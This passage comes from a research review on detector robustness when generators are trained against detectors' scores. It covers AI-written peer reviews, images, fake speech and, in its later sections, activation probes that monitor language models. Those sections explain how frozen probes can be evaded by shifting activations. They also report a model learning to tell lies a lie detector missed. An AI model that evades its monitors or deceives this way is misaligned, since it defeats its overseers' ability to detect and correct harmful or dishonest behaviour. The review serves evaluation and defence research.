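4. They continued training the base detector on the ordinary and difficult reviews together.

The four reward detectors work in different ways, so that the generators would not learn to fool only one kind. An early version of PeerReveal has 40% of the weight and compares individual claims in a review with claims in AI-generated reviews of the same paper. SEM-Detect has 30% and uses summary statistics of such claims and of the wording. RADAR and ANCHOR have 15% each, and ANCHOR compares the whole review with an AI-generated one. The early version of PeerReveal was trained only on ordinary machine-learning reviews. The released version came later and was never used in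 the reward.

A review could earn credit for evading the detectors only if it was also usable. A language model that did not see the detectors' scores rated the review's coherence, usefulness, relevance to the paper and lack of repetition. A second model also scored the review, and each model's average had to be at least 3 out of 5. Rewrites had to keep the original reviewer's judgement, reasons and stance. These checks worked less well outside machine learning. In the evaluation, nearly all machine-learning reviews passed before and after generator training, but the number that passed in the other two fields fell from 135 to 100.

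The test set, PeerShift, has 5,430 reviews, split equally among human, AI-generated and AI-rewritten. Li, Duarte and Li report that pooled Macro-F1, the average of the three classes' F1 scores with all fields combined, rose from 70.52% for the base detector to 82.40% for the released one. The released detector recognised 91% of AI-generated reviews, up from 66%, and both detectors labelled fewer than 2% of human reviews as AI-generated. In machine learning, however, the share of human reviews recognised as human fell from 94% to 84%. Across all fields, most of the human reviews that the released detector misclassified were labelled AI-rewritten.

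The extra data alone does not explain the improvement. When the developers replaced the difficult examples with the same number of ordinary ones from an untrained generator, Macro-F1 averaged 72.4% over three runs, compared with 81.2% with the difficult examples and 71.0% for the base detector.

Model selection could have inflated the result. The developers chose among versions of the detector using development sets whose reviews covered different papers from those in the test set but were written by the same methods. When they always kept the last version instead, the average over five runs fell from 81.5% to 80.1%, so the bias looks small compared with a gain of more than ten points.

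### The trained generators still get through

No one trained a generator against the released PeerReveal. But its developers did run it on the generators trained against its early version and the other three reward detectors. The table shows the share of AI-generated reviews that several detectors missed, with thresholds set to flag about 5% of human reviews:

| Detector | Part in the training loop | Missed before generator training | Missed after |
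|---|---|---|---|
| SEM-Detect | supplied reward | 61.6% | 100.0% |
| ANCHOR | supplied reward | 41.7% | 95.1% |
| RADAR | supplied reward | 85.3% | 78.6% |
| PeerReveal, base | early version supplied reward | 18.0% | 95.7% |
| PeerReveal, released | learned from the generators' reviews | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| EditLens | none | 0.3% | 40.6% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | none | 10.2% | 30.0% |
| RoBERTa, difficult data added | learned from the generators' reviews | 0.9% | 42.6% |

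The released detector missed about half of the trained generators' reviews, even though its training data included other reviews from those generators. The share missed was 63% in machine learning, 40% for *Nature Communications* and zero for PeerJ. Two thirds of the reviews were about machine learning, so the pooled figure mostly reflects that field. A generator trained on the released detector's own scores might well evade it more often. Li, Duarte and Li acknowledge that an adversary can always target a fixed detector, and they completed only one round of retraining.

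EditLens, which estimates how much AI has edited a text, was not used to train the generators. It missed almost no reviews before the training and two in five afterwards, so the training removed features from the generators' text that detectors beyond the original four also rely on. RADAR is the exception among the reward detectors. Its accuracy was already low before the training, and at this threshold it missed slightly fewer reviews afterwards.

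Training the RoBERTa detector on difficult reviews improved its performance on a fixed test set but did not make it harder for the trained generators to evade. Its Macro-F1 on PeerShift rose from 59.0% to 73.0%, yet the generators evaded it 42.6% of the time, compared with 30.0% for the ordinary version. When the threshold flagged only 1% of human reviews, the two versions missed about the same share of generated reviews.

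### New models that have not trained against a detector

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvoBench* that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security because language models keep changing. According to *WaveDetect* (2026), their benchmark covers version updates, fine-tuning and pruning (removing parts of a model), and includes several releases of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude. *SPADE* (2026) notes that detection is inconsistent between versions as well as between models. An accuracy figure for "GPT-4o" is therefore incomplete without the release date. Newer models have since replaced these, but comparing versions is still a useful way to measure ordinary drift.

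*PeerReveal* gives a rough idea of how much different changes matter. In one experiment, Li, Duarte and Li trained both PeerReveal and SEM-Detect only on ordinary machine-learning reviews, then measured Macro-F1 on four test sets:

| Test reviews | SEM-Detect | PeerReveal |
|---|---|---|
| Models and prompts used in training | 84.1% | 96.0% |
| New models | 71.6% | 93.1% |
| New models and new prompts | 69.2% | 88.0% |
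| PeerShift, machine learning | 34.4% | 48.1% |

PeerReveal lost about 3 points on new models, another 5 on new prompts, and 40 more on PeerShift. To build PeerShift, its developers searched for writing instructions that lowered the detection rates of several earlier detectors while keeping the reviews useful. They did not train the models that wrote the reviews, so selecting instructions by their effect on detectors may greatly weaken detection even when the generator is not trained. PeerShift also uses newer models, which probably account for some of the drop.

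Some of those models were much harder to detect than others. The base detector trained on all three fields recognised 98% of the machine-learning reviews by Qwen3-Next but only 2% of those by Grok 4.3. After training on the difficult examples, it recognised 100% and 87% respectively. Each figure is based on 61 reviews, but the base detector's gap between the two models is far too large to be due to chance. An average over models would have hidden its almost complete failure on Grok 4.3.

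Recent models' writing can still be distinguishable from a person's when an older detector fails on it. When Li, Duarte and Li compared only human and fully AI-generated reviews in PeerShift, RADAR had an AUROC of 0.776 and caught 5% of the generated ones at a false positive rate of 1%. On the same reviews, EditLens had an AUROC of 0.980 but caught only 37% at that false positive rate. Its AUROC implies a TV of at least 0.80 between the human reviews and the pooled AI-generated ones.

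Part of PeerReveal's improvement seems specific to PeerShift. Training on the difficult examples raised its Macro-F1 by 11.9 points on PeerShift, but by only 4.9 and 2.3 points on two benchmarks built by other groups. On the first of those two, it correctly labelled only 48% of fully AI-generated reviews and mislabelled about half as AI-rewritten. It did better with two public reviewing agents, Google Deep Review and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, correctly labelling all 35 of their reviews. The base detector had caught all 25 of Stanford's but only four of Google's ten. The improvement on Google's reviews is therefore based on a small sample, but one from a system that the detector's developers had not built.

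The PAN and ELOQUENT shared tasks are research contests in which some teams write texts meant to fool detectors that other teams have built. These contests can reveal weaknesses that a detector's developers would not think to look for. They come close to a test against the final detector only if the writers can see how it classifies their texts and revise them before submitting.

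## Evidence from detectors of synthetic images and speech

Image and speech detectors, like text detectors, can lose accuracy because of ordinary drift between generators or because developers trained a generator on the detectors' scores. Researchers need different tests to distinguish these causes.

### Testing in order of release

In a time-ordered test, researchers train a detector on images from generators released up to a certain date and test it on images from later ones. They then add the later generators' images to the training data and repeat the test with the next releases. They test the detector on each new generator's images twice, before and after it has trained on images from that generator.

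Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, using 14 generators released between June 2020 and March 2023. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to distinguish generated images from ordinary web images, adding one generator at a time. After training on a generator, the detector caught at least 96% of that generator's held-back images, with an AUROC of 1.00 for every generator.

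The detector's results on generators it had not yet been trained on depended on the measure. After training on two generators, the detector caught only 15% of images from the third, GLIDE, but its AUROC on GLIDE was perfect, so a different threshold would have caught nearly all of them. For at least eight of the nine generators after DALL·E 2, the fifth, the AUROC was 0.98 or higher before the detector had trained on them. The true positive rate varied much more, and it was fairly low for Adobe Firefly, the last generator, even after training on the other 13.

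*AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark with 36 generators released from 2017 to August 2024. It divides them, in order of release, into nine windows of four, trains a detector on all windows up to a given point and tests it on the next. The best baseline detector, built on the image model DINOv2, had an average AUROC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 84% on the next window. When it scored five crops of each picture instead of a resized version of the whole, the AUROC fell by less than 0.01, but accuracy fell to 79%. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) has since adopted the benchmark.

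Accuracy fell unevenly over time. It fell most for the window that contains three versions of Stable Diffusion, which was a major change in how image generators work. It fell less for a window of four generators released in November and December 2021, immediately after the previous window. Pellegrini and colleagues note no such drop for the last window, although its generators span more than a year.

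### The newest image generators

A time-ordered benchmark also goes out of date. *AIGI-26* (2026) points out that benchmark scores reflect the generator versions available when researchers built the dataset. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) reports that existing detectors, some with published accuracies above 95%, did much worse on a broader, more recent set of images.

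*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares five detectors on 33 generators, including recent ones such as GPT-Image-2, Midjourney v7 and Nano Banana Pro. Its published averages imply that its own detector, FOX, had an AUROC of about 0.98 on the 12 oldest generators and 0.93 on the 14 newest. The AUROC of another detector, DINO-MAC, fell from about 0.98 to 0.86. A test on the older generators alone would have made the two look equally good.

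A third detector, SPAI, did slightly better on the newest generators (about 0.83) than on the oldest (about 0.81), so newer images are not harder for every detector. FOX's developers ran the comparison themselves, and they based the cut-off dates on the dataset they used to choose among versions of each detector rather than the training data.

### Shortcuts from file format and size

A detector can also fail on a new generator because the images come in a different file format. Many research datasets store genuine photographs as JPEG files, which lose some detail in compression, and generated images as PNG files, which do not. A detector trained on such data may learn to recognise JPEG compression. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GenImage, a large dataset with images from eight generators.

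Detectors trained on GenImage missed many more generated images after researchers compressed the images slightly. Compression might have destroyed traces left by the generator, so the researchers also tested genuine photographs, which contain no such traces. They took photographs stored as PNG files and compressed them as JPEG files. A detector trained on Midjourney images wrongly flagged about 20% of the uncompressed photographs, 5% after light compression and none after heavy compression. The detector must therefore have been using compression as a sign of authenticity.

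Detectors also used image size as a shortcut. Each generator made images of one fixed size, while the photographs varied in size. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images they had trained on.

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors on photographs and generated images with matching compression and similar sizes, using a training set less than a quarter the size of the original. Average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a newer type of network. The two tests were not quite identical, because the retrained detectors' test images also lacked the compression gap.

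Removing the shortcuts lowered the accuracy of detectors trained on Stable Diffusion by about 7 points on Wukong, which makes images of the same size as Stable Diffusion's. The size shortcut had inflated these detectors' accuracy on generators with the same image size and reduced it on the others.

These shortcuts make the time-ordered results harder to interpret. Grommelt and colleagues list the data of Epstein and colleagues among the datasets with the JPEG and PNG gap, so part of the high AUROC on unseen generators may come from file format. Pellegrini and colleagues compressed, resized and cropped all their test images in similar ways. That reduces the problem but may not remove it, because photographs that were already JPEG files are compressed twice.

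Later researchers have built tests that control for differences in compression between genuine and generated images. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses one dataset in which no images are compressed and another in which genuine and generated images have similar compression. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed photographs, so readers can see which detectors depend on the difference.

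### Detector scores as a reward for realism

Some developers use detectors to make generated images look more like photographs. In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev using the scores of two detectors, Forensic-Chat and OmniAID, as rewards, along with a reward for matching the prompt. They also trained a language model to rewrite users' prompts. They describe no updates to the detectors during training, so both detectors were apparently frozen.

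They then scored the images with the two reward detectors and two held-out ones, Effort and the general-purpose model GPT-5. The table gives the average probability that each assigned to an image being real:

| Detector | Part in training | FLUX.1-dev | RealGen | RealGen with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | supplied reward | 41% | 71% | 81% |
| OmniAID | supplied reward | 21% | 38% | 47% |
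| Effort | none | 15% | 32% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | none | 43% | 93% | 97% |

Both held-out detectors also gave the trained generator higher scores, and GPT-5's scores rose the most. Ye and colleagues conclude that the generator learned realism in general and did not merely overfit to the two reward detectors. The results show that the increase in scores was not limited to those two detectors, but the held-out detectors may share blind spots with them, as similar text detectors did in the experiments of Nicks and colleagues.

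The main comparisons of realism used GPT-5 in place of human judges to choose the more realistic of two images, one generated and one a genuine photograph of a similar scene. GPT-5 chose FLUX.1-dev's image 13% of the time, RealGen's 43%, and RealGen's with rewritten prompts 50%, which is chance level. These results do not independently confirm the GPT-5 scores in the table, because GPT-5 produced both.

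With rewritten prompts, RealGen's images scored lower than FLUX.1-dev's on three models that predict human preferences. Ye and colleagues argue that such models can score artistic images higher than realistic ones, so a lower score does not necessarily mean an image is less realistic.

The table does not give detection accuracies, and readers cannot tell from an average probability of 38% how many images pass at a given threshold. The paper also gives no matching scores for genuine photographs, so readers cannot calculate a false positive rate or an AUROC. Ye and colleagues did not report refitting a detector on RealGen's images, and such a detector might still separate them from photographs easily.

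Other rewards provide a partial control. When Ye and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore or HPSv2.1, two models that predict human preferences, Effort's average probability was 13% and 11%, slightly below the original 15%. Reward training in general therefore does not explain the rise to 32%. But RealGen also had ordinary fine-tuning, mainly on real photographs, before the detector reward, and the comparison does not show how much that step contributed.

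Comparing unrelated generators would be much less informative. Forensic-Chat gave images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, which was not part of this training, an average probability of 76%. This was higher than its average for RealGen's images made without rewritten prompts. Effort gave the same GPT-Image-1 images only 6%. A high score from one detector is not evidence that a generator's developers trained it on that detector's scores.

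### Updating the reward during training

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model alongside the generator, Stable Diffusion 3. Their method, Adv-GRPO, trains the reward model to score a set of reference images high and the generator's latest images low. With PickScore as the reward model, they updated PickScore whenever the generated images scored higher on average than the reference images, which they took as a sign that the generator was exploiting it.

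Twelve people compared images from Adv-GRPO with images from a generator trained on a fixed PickScore, and they preferred the quality of the Adv-GRPO images in 70% of comparisons. The PickScores of the two were almost equal, at 22.78 and 22.82, so the fixed reward did not reflect a difference that people could see.

Updating did not remove all of PickScore's bias. Compared with the original Stable Diffusion 3, the version trained with the updated PickScore looked more attractive to the judges but lost some image quality. Mao and colleagues got better results with a reward built on the image model DINOv2, where they kept training only a small classifier on top of DINOv2. The judges preferred images from the generator trained with this reward to the original model's on attractiveness, quality and match to the prompt.

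This is evidence that an adapting reward can improve images, but it provides little evidence about detection. Mao and colleagues did not test an outside detector. Their reference images also came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so even a perfect imitation of them would contain Qwen-Image's flaws. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Effort gave Qwen-Image's pictures an average 17% probability of being real.

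### Speech attacks tuned against stand-in detectors

ASVspoof is a series of contests for detectors of fake speech. Organisers usually cannot tune fake recordings against the contestants' detectors, because those detectors do not exist yet. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe how the fifth contest used stand-ins:

1. One group of volunteers built speech generators, and the organisers trained stand-in detectors on their recordings.
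2. Another group built new generators, checked how well their cloned voices fooled the stand-ins, and tuned the generators accordingly.
3. The tuned generators produced recordings for the contest. Seven of the 16 attacks in the final test also used filters designed to fool a detector, a speaker-verification system (which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person) or both.
4. Contestants trained their own detectors without access to the stand-ins and ran them on the final test.

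The stand-in detectors supplied the feedback, and the contestants' detectors were held out. The final test therefore measures whether tuning against one set of detectors also works against others. The organisers also applied the same range of audio compression to genuine and fake recordings, so format is less useful for telling them apart.

The contest reports each detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fake recordings as often as it wrongly flags genuine ones. Guessing at random would give 50%. Two established detectors, AASIST and RawNet2, had equal error rates of 29.1% and 36.0%. The best contestant limited to the contest's training data reached 8.6%, and the best one allowed to use outside data reached 2.6%.

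Tuning may explain part of the established detectors' poor results, especially since the stand-in detectors included the same two designs. But Wang and colleagues also cite more advanced generators and genuine recordings made outside studios as reasons. They don't report error rates for the same generators before tuning, so how much tuning contributed is unknown.

An equal error rate also assumes that someone can find the right threshold. The contestant with the 2.6% rate submitted scores on a different scale from the one the organisers had assumed, so its detector passed every fake recording at their preset threshold. Rescaling the scores could fix this, but a user who installed the detector with that threshold would have had no protection.

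### With and without an added filter

The organisers added some of the filters to attacks that also appear unfiltered, which allows a narrower comparison. The attack that was least effective against speaker verification without a filter became more threatening with one.

The evidence for detection is less direct. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) names seven attacks among those that were particularly hard for its model to classify. The model combines speaker verification with detection of fake speech. Six of the seven attacks use filters, although filtered attacks make up fewer than half of the final test. The seventh used MaryTTS, an older speech generator, with no added filter. This suggests that the filters make fake speech harder to recognise, but doesn't show how much harder.

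The underlying generator can matter just as much. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a detector's equal error rate on individual attacks. The lowest and highest rates, 0.48% and 7.74%, were both for pretrained generators without a filter. A filtered attack aimed at speaker verification had a rate of 4.97%. Audio compression made less difference than the choice of attack.

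Newer detectors do very well on the same test. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's report on its own product, gives an equal error rate of 0.14% and claims to detect 15 of the 16 attacks, including both kinds of filter, at least 99.9% of the time. It lists equal error rates of 0.38% to 0.79% for four other commercial detectors. But the attacks have not changed since 2024, and nobody tuned them against these products. The low rates show that detectors can now detect those attacks. The output of a generator tuned on one of the new detectors could be much harder for that detector to recognise.

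### Rounds between generator and detector teams

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the GenAI programme, in which some teams submit generators and others submit detectors. NIST (2025) published results from a text pilot in which detectors had to distinguish human-written from machine-written article summaries. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) extended the plan to images made entirely by AI. NIST lists its 2026 image and audio challenges as upcoming and a new text challenge for October 2026.

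Repeated rounds of testing could show whether detectors keep up with generators. A fall in detector accuracy between rounds could have several causes, since a team might change its generator in response to the detectors' results or switch to a newer model. NIST could separate these causes by asking some teams to submit, as a control, a second version of their generator developed without access to the detectors' results.

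### Which designs can attribute a decline to feedback

Time-ordered tests cannot show whether feedback caused a decline in detector accuracy, because each new generator differs from earlier ones in many ways. They estimate ordinary drift only if developers have not used the detectors to train their generators. If a benchmark included RealGen as just another 2025 release, the effect of its detector reward would be mistaken for drift.

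Among the image studies, RealGen's comparison of rewards comes closest to a complete test. It still lacks a no-feedback control that starts from the same fine-tuned model, and results from the held-out detectors on genuine photographs. In Adv-GRPO, differences in image quality can be attributed to the training method, but the study tested no detector outside the training loop.

ASVspoof 5 includes some attacks both with and without a filter, which makes it possible to isolate the filter's effect. The cleanest pair for detection is A17, the speech generator ZMM-TTS, and A18, the same attack with a filter aimed at detectors. Both appear only in the final test, so a contestant limited to the contest's training data could not have trained on either. The effect of the earlier tuning is harder to isolate, because the volunteers had already tuned the generators against the stand-in detectors. The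 organisers could measure it by also testing recordings made with each generator before its makers saw those detectors' scores.

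## Evidence from detectors that read a language model's activations or reasoning

Text, image and speech detectors analyse a generator's finished output. With a language model, researchers can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token it reads or writes. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Wehner and Fritz note in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) that probes can detect some behaviour, such as deception, that is hard to recognise from the words alone.

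### What a probe reads

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activations h by a weight and adds up the results:

z(h) = w · h + b

A score above zero counts as a sign of the unwanted property. A researcher finds the weights w and the constant b by running labelled texts through the model, recording the activations at one layer, and fitting the probe to separate the two labels.

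When a generator is trained on a detector's score, the detector's accuracy is harder to establish for a probe than for a text detector, because the generator also computes the activations that the probe reads. A generator has to change its text to lower a text detector's score, but it may be able to lower a probe's score by changing only its activations and writing the same text.

Suppose a probe gives every harmful answer a score of 2 and every harmless answer a score of −2, and flags scores above 0. Training then shifts the activations so that every score falls by 3, to −1 for harmful answers and −5 for harmless ones. The probe no longer flags anything, but the model can still give the same answers if its later layers adjust to the shift. The probe's AUROC is still 1, and moving the threshold to −3 would make it classify every answer correctly again, but someone who kept the old threshold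 would think the model had stopped giving harmful answers.

An experiment therefore has to measure separately whether the model's behaviour improved, which someone must judge without the probe, and whether a detector can still recognise the bad behaviour that remains. A model might become more honest and also harder to monitor, or it might lie as often as before while a new probe still detects the lies easily.

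### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, reports both outcomes. For the experiments on harmfulness, the researchers chose two models that readily answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. They fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset. Each of up to 50 training steps then went as follows:

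1. The model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. The probe scored every token of the answers, and the training program adjusted the model to push the scores down to −1 or lower. A KL penalty limited changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests.
3. In one condition, the probe stayed frozen. In another, the researchers ran the original labelled answers through the changed model and continued fitting the probe to the new activations.

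They also tried replacing the probe with an entirely new one after every step. Some runs used a set of 16 non-linear probes and counted a token as harmful if any probe flagged it.

With frozen probes, the training loss reached zero, but the models' harmfulness scores stayed above 0.40 on the 100 prompts that the researchers used to follow the training. These scores come from StrongREJECT, an automatic rating from 0 to 1 that is higher for more harmful answers. The table gives the scores on 40 other harmful prompts, along with the AUROC of a refit probe, which the researchers fitted from scratch to the trained model's activations:

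| Probes used in training | Mistral: harm | Mistral: refit AUROC | Llama: harm | Llama: refit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| One linear, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| One linear, replaced each step | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
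| 16 non-linear, replaced each step | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The frozen probes failed much like the hypothetical one above. The average scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful average was below the threshold, although the two groups remained separable. When the researchers updated the linear probe during training, its weight vector rotated by up to 90 degrees as the activations moved. A shift in activations that lowered the scores at one step therefore did not keep them low, and changing the answers probably became the easier way to lower them.

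For comparison, the researchers trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers instead of a probe. With 750 pairs, DPO lowered the harmfulness score to 0.15 on Mistral but only to 0.52 on Llama.

An updated probe keeps adapting, like the discriminator in a GAN. But a discriminator trains on the generator's latest outputs, whereas these probes trained on the same 1,500 labelled answers throughout, and only the activations for those answers changed. Because the probe never learns from answers written by the model being trained, it avoids the false labels that affected Hallucination Self-Play, but it also cannot learn to recognise new kinds of harmful answers that the model starts to write.

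The refit AUROCs are about the same in every row, so a refit probe worked about as well on models that had remained harmful as on those that had improved. This is encouraging for monitoring, but it is not an advantage of updated probes over frozen ones. With 250 test answers of each label, the standard error is about 0.015, so most differences between rows are too small to interpret.

### Honesty under pressure

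The same researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against updated probes for dishonesty. They measured its honesty with MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict that belief. The honesty score is the share of answers under pressure that do not contradict the stated belief. It rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with the non-linear set and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. Refit probes had an AUROC of 0.98 on the model trained with the single probe and 0.99 on the model trained with the non-linear set, compared with 0.99 before training.

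The gains in honesty are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best of up to 30 versions of each model using the same 100 MASK prompts they used to measure the gains. If the errors are independent, this selection could add about 0.09 to the score, which would explain only part of each gain. The harmfulness scores in the table avoid this problem because they come from prompts the researchers didn't use to choose the version.

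### Disrupted answers and later training

A model can score low on harmfulness without having learned to refuse. The versions trained with updated probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their answers to harmful requests. When a user asked for a bomb tutorial, the trained Llama model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many were broken text, especially from Mistral. One was a short introduction followed by the numbers from 1 to 61.

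StrongREJECT gives broken text a low score because such text can't help anyone do harm, so a low score is better evidence of safety than of good judgement. The damage seems largely confined to harmful requests, since the selected versions kept at least 95% of their performance on general benchmarks and refused no more than 6% of 250 safe prompts. On MASK, the answers stayed coherent and relevant, so broken text does not explain the gain in honesty.

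The models also resisted two standard attacks, one that adds a computed string to the request and one that supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. With the updated non-linear set, the harmfulness scores under both attacks were 0.01 for Mistral and 0.07 for Llama, compared with 0.34 to 0.77 before training. But neither attack was adapted to the probe training. The researchers say the results cannot establish security, and cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which attacks bypassed the activation-based defences they were optimised against.

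Ordinary further training did far more damage than those attacks. After the researchers trained the Llama model on 400 harmless conversations, its harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The same training raised the score of the original Llama 3, which had its usual safety training, only from 0.11 to 0.12. The probe training may have made only a small change to a model that was still harmful underneath, and further training may have overridden that change, but the researchers have not tested this explanation. If G1 owes its safety to this method, an ordinary update could make G2 harmful again without any training on a detector's scores.

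### Whose text the refit probes read

To get the refit AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, the researchers ran answers from the dataset through each trained model and tested whether a new probe could separate harmful answers from harmless ones. The result shows that the models still represent harmful and harmless text differently when they process text they did not write.

A monitor has to detect harmful answers that the model writes itself, and the model might represent writing such an answer differently from reading one. Training lowered the probe's scores only on the model's own answers, so hidden changes are most likely on those answers.

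*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also tests refit probes on other data, including the original models' answers to the training prompts. On those answers, the AUROCs for harmfulness were between 0.91 and 1.00, compared with 0.97 and 0.98 before training. The answers are closer to the text that a monitor would see, but the trained models did not write them either.

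The results for dishonesty depended heavily on the data. The AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 come from a part of Liars' Bench in which models are instructed to deceive. On MASK, the benchmark that showed the improvement, the AUROC was 0.73 before training and 0.72 or 0.69 afterwards. Training hardly changed it, but it was low enough that an auditor with such a probe would have trouble finding the dishonest answers that remained.

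The researchers give one example of a refit probe scoring a trained model's own text. In a harmless dessert recipe, the probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", which they take as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable. Flagging the recipe because of those scores would be a false alarm.

A stronger test would use the trained models' own harmful answers. The models trained against frozen probes still wrote many of these, as did the Llama model after the 400 harmless conversations. A tester could label these answers, fit a new probe on some of them, and report how many of the rest it detects at a low, fixed false positive rate.

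### Choosing answers and penalising activations

Wehner and Fritz's experiments come closer to this test because their probes apparently read the trained model's own answers. They studied toxic replies to online comments using Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, and compared two ways of using a probe.

With DPO, the model wrote five answers to each comment before training. Either a text classifier or the probes chose the least and most toxic of them, and the model learned to prefer the former. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to reproduce toxic comments, and a penalty discouraged activations that the probe scored as toxic. About 22% or 23% of the model's answers were toxic before training. The last three columns of the table give AUROCs:

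| Training | Toxic answers | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Refit probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

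Under DPO, the probes stayed accurate even though they were used to choose the training examples. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model keeps the features a probe reads because they are needed to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. A simpler explanation may be that the probe only sorted existing answers, so training rewarded the model for preferring certain words without directly pushing it to change its activations for those words. The penalty in SFT did push the model to change its activations, and the AUROC of the single training probe was somewhat lower than without the penalty.

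The weakest result, 0.770 after training with the text classifier, is hard to interpret because the same classifier also supplied the toxicity labels for the test. If the model had learned to write toxic answers that the classifier missed, a probe's correct detections of those answers would be counted as errors. The refit probes also did worse than the older held-out ones, although a refit probe could in principle have learned the same weights. They may have had too little data, since there were fewer toxic answers to learn from after training.

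Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary if developers can refit a probe. Their evidence is weak because they ran each condition once and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts. The difference between 11% and 15% is therefore four answers. Refitting is also easy for toxicity because a classifier can label new examples quickly, whereas new examples of deception may require careful human checking.

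They also believe that the SFT penalty lowered all the probe's scores but mostly preserved their order. If so, the AUROCs in the table would understate how badly a monitor with the old threshold would perform, as they would for the frozen probes in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments.

### When an undetected lie earns more than the truth

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a case in which the reward favours undetected lies. Their dataset has about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. Simulated low-cost reviewers prefer a deceptive answer unless a probe flags it, in which case a more careful reviewer rejects it. The reward is 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for an undetected lie and −1 for a detected lie.

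The probe only helps to label the pairs. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, then trains either directly on the labeled pairs with DPO or by reinforcement learning with GRPO. Under GRPO, the model writes its own answers, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them.

If the probe catches a share t of all lies, a model that lies without regard to the probe earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is more than the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if t is below one third. But when Cundy and Gleave used GRPO with a probe that caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, 93% of the trained model's answers were lies. Lying indiscriminately would have earned only about 0.29 per answer, so the model had evidently learned which lies the probe missed.

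The outcome depended on three conditions:

- **The detector's true positive rate.** With a probe that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the answers after GRPO were deceptive. When the rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%, the share rose sharply to more than 85%.
- **The training algorithm.** DPO produced deceptive answers less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, for example 15% with a probe that caught 82% of lies. Cundy and Gleave think this is because a model trained with DPO cannot try out new answers and learn which ones get past the probe.
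- **The KL penalty.** With GRPO and a probe that caught about 68% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and a strong one brought deception close to zero. With a probe that caught 91%, the penalty mattered much less.

Gao and colleagues found that, for reward models, the penalty worked only like stopping early. Here, by contrast, it kept the model near an honest starting point, but it could not be expected to do the same for a model that started out deceptive.

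Throughout the experiment, the probe read the original model's activations as that model processed the answers, so the trained model could evade the probe only by changing its wording. The probe was thus closer to a text detector than to a monitor of the trained model's internals, and Cundy and Gleave found that some wordings could fool it. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit an activation-based detector through its text alone, but it does not test whether training also changes activations in ways that hide a lie.

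The frozen probe scored most answers by the model that lied 93% of the time below the threshold used in training, but it still scored many of them well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also produced more false positives. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping additional detectors out of training to check for evasion.

### Other conditions

The probe's design may also matter. Wehner and Fritz report that Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that language models learned to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning, but not probes that use attention or max-pooling. Max-pooling uses the strongest sign of the unwanted property in an answer instead of an average, which makes it harder to hide one suspicious token among many harmless ones.

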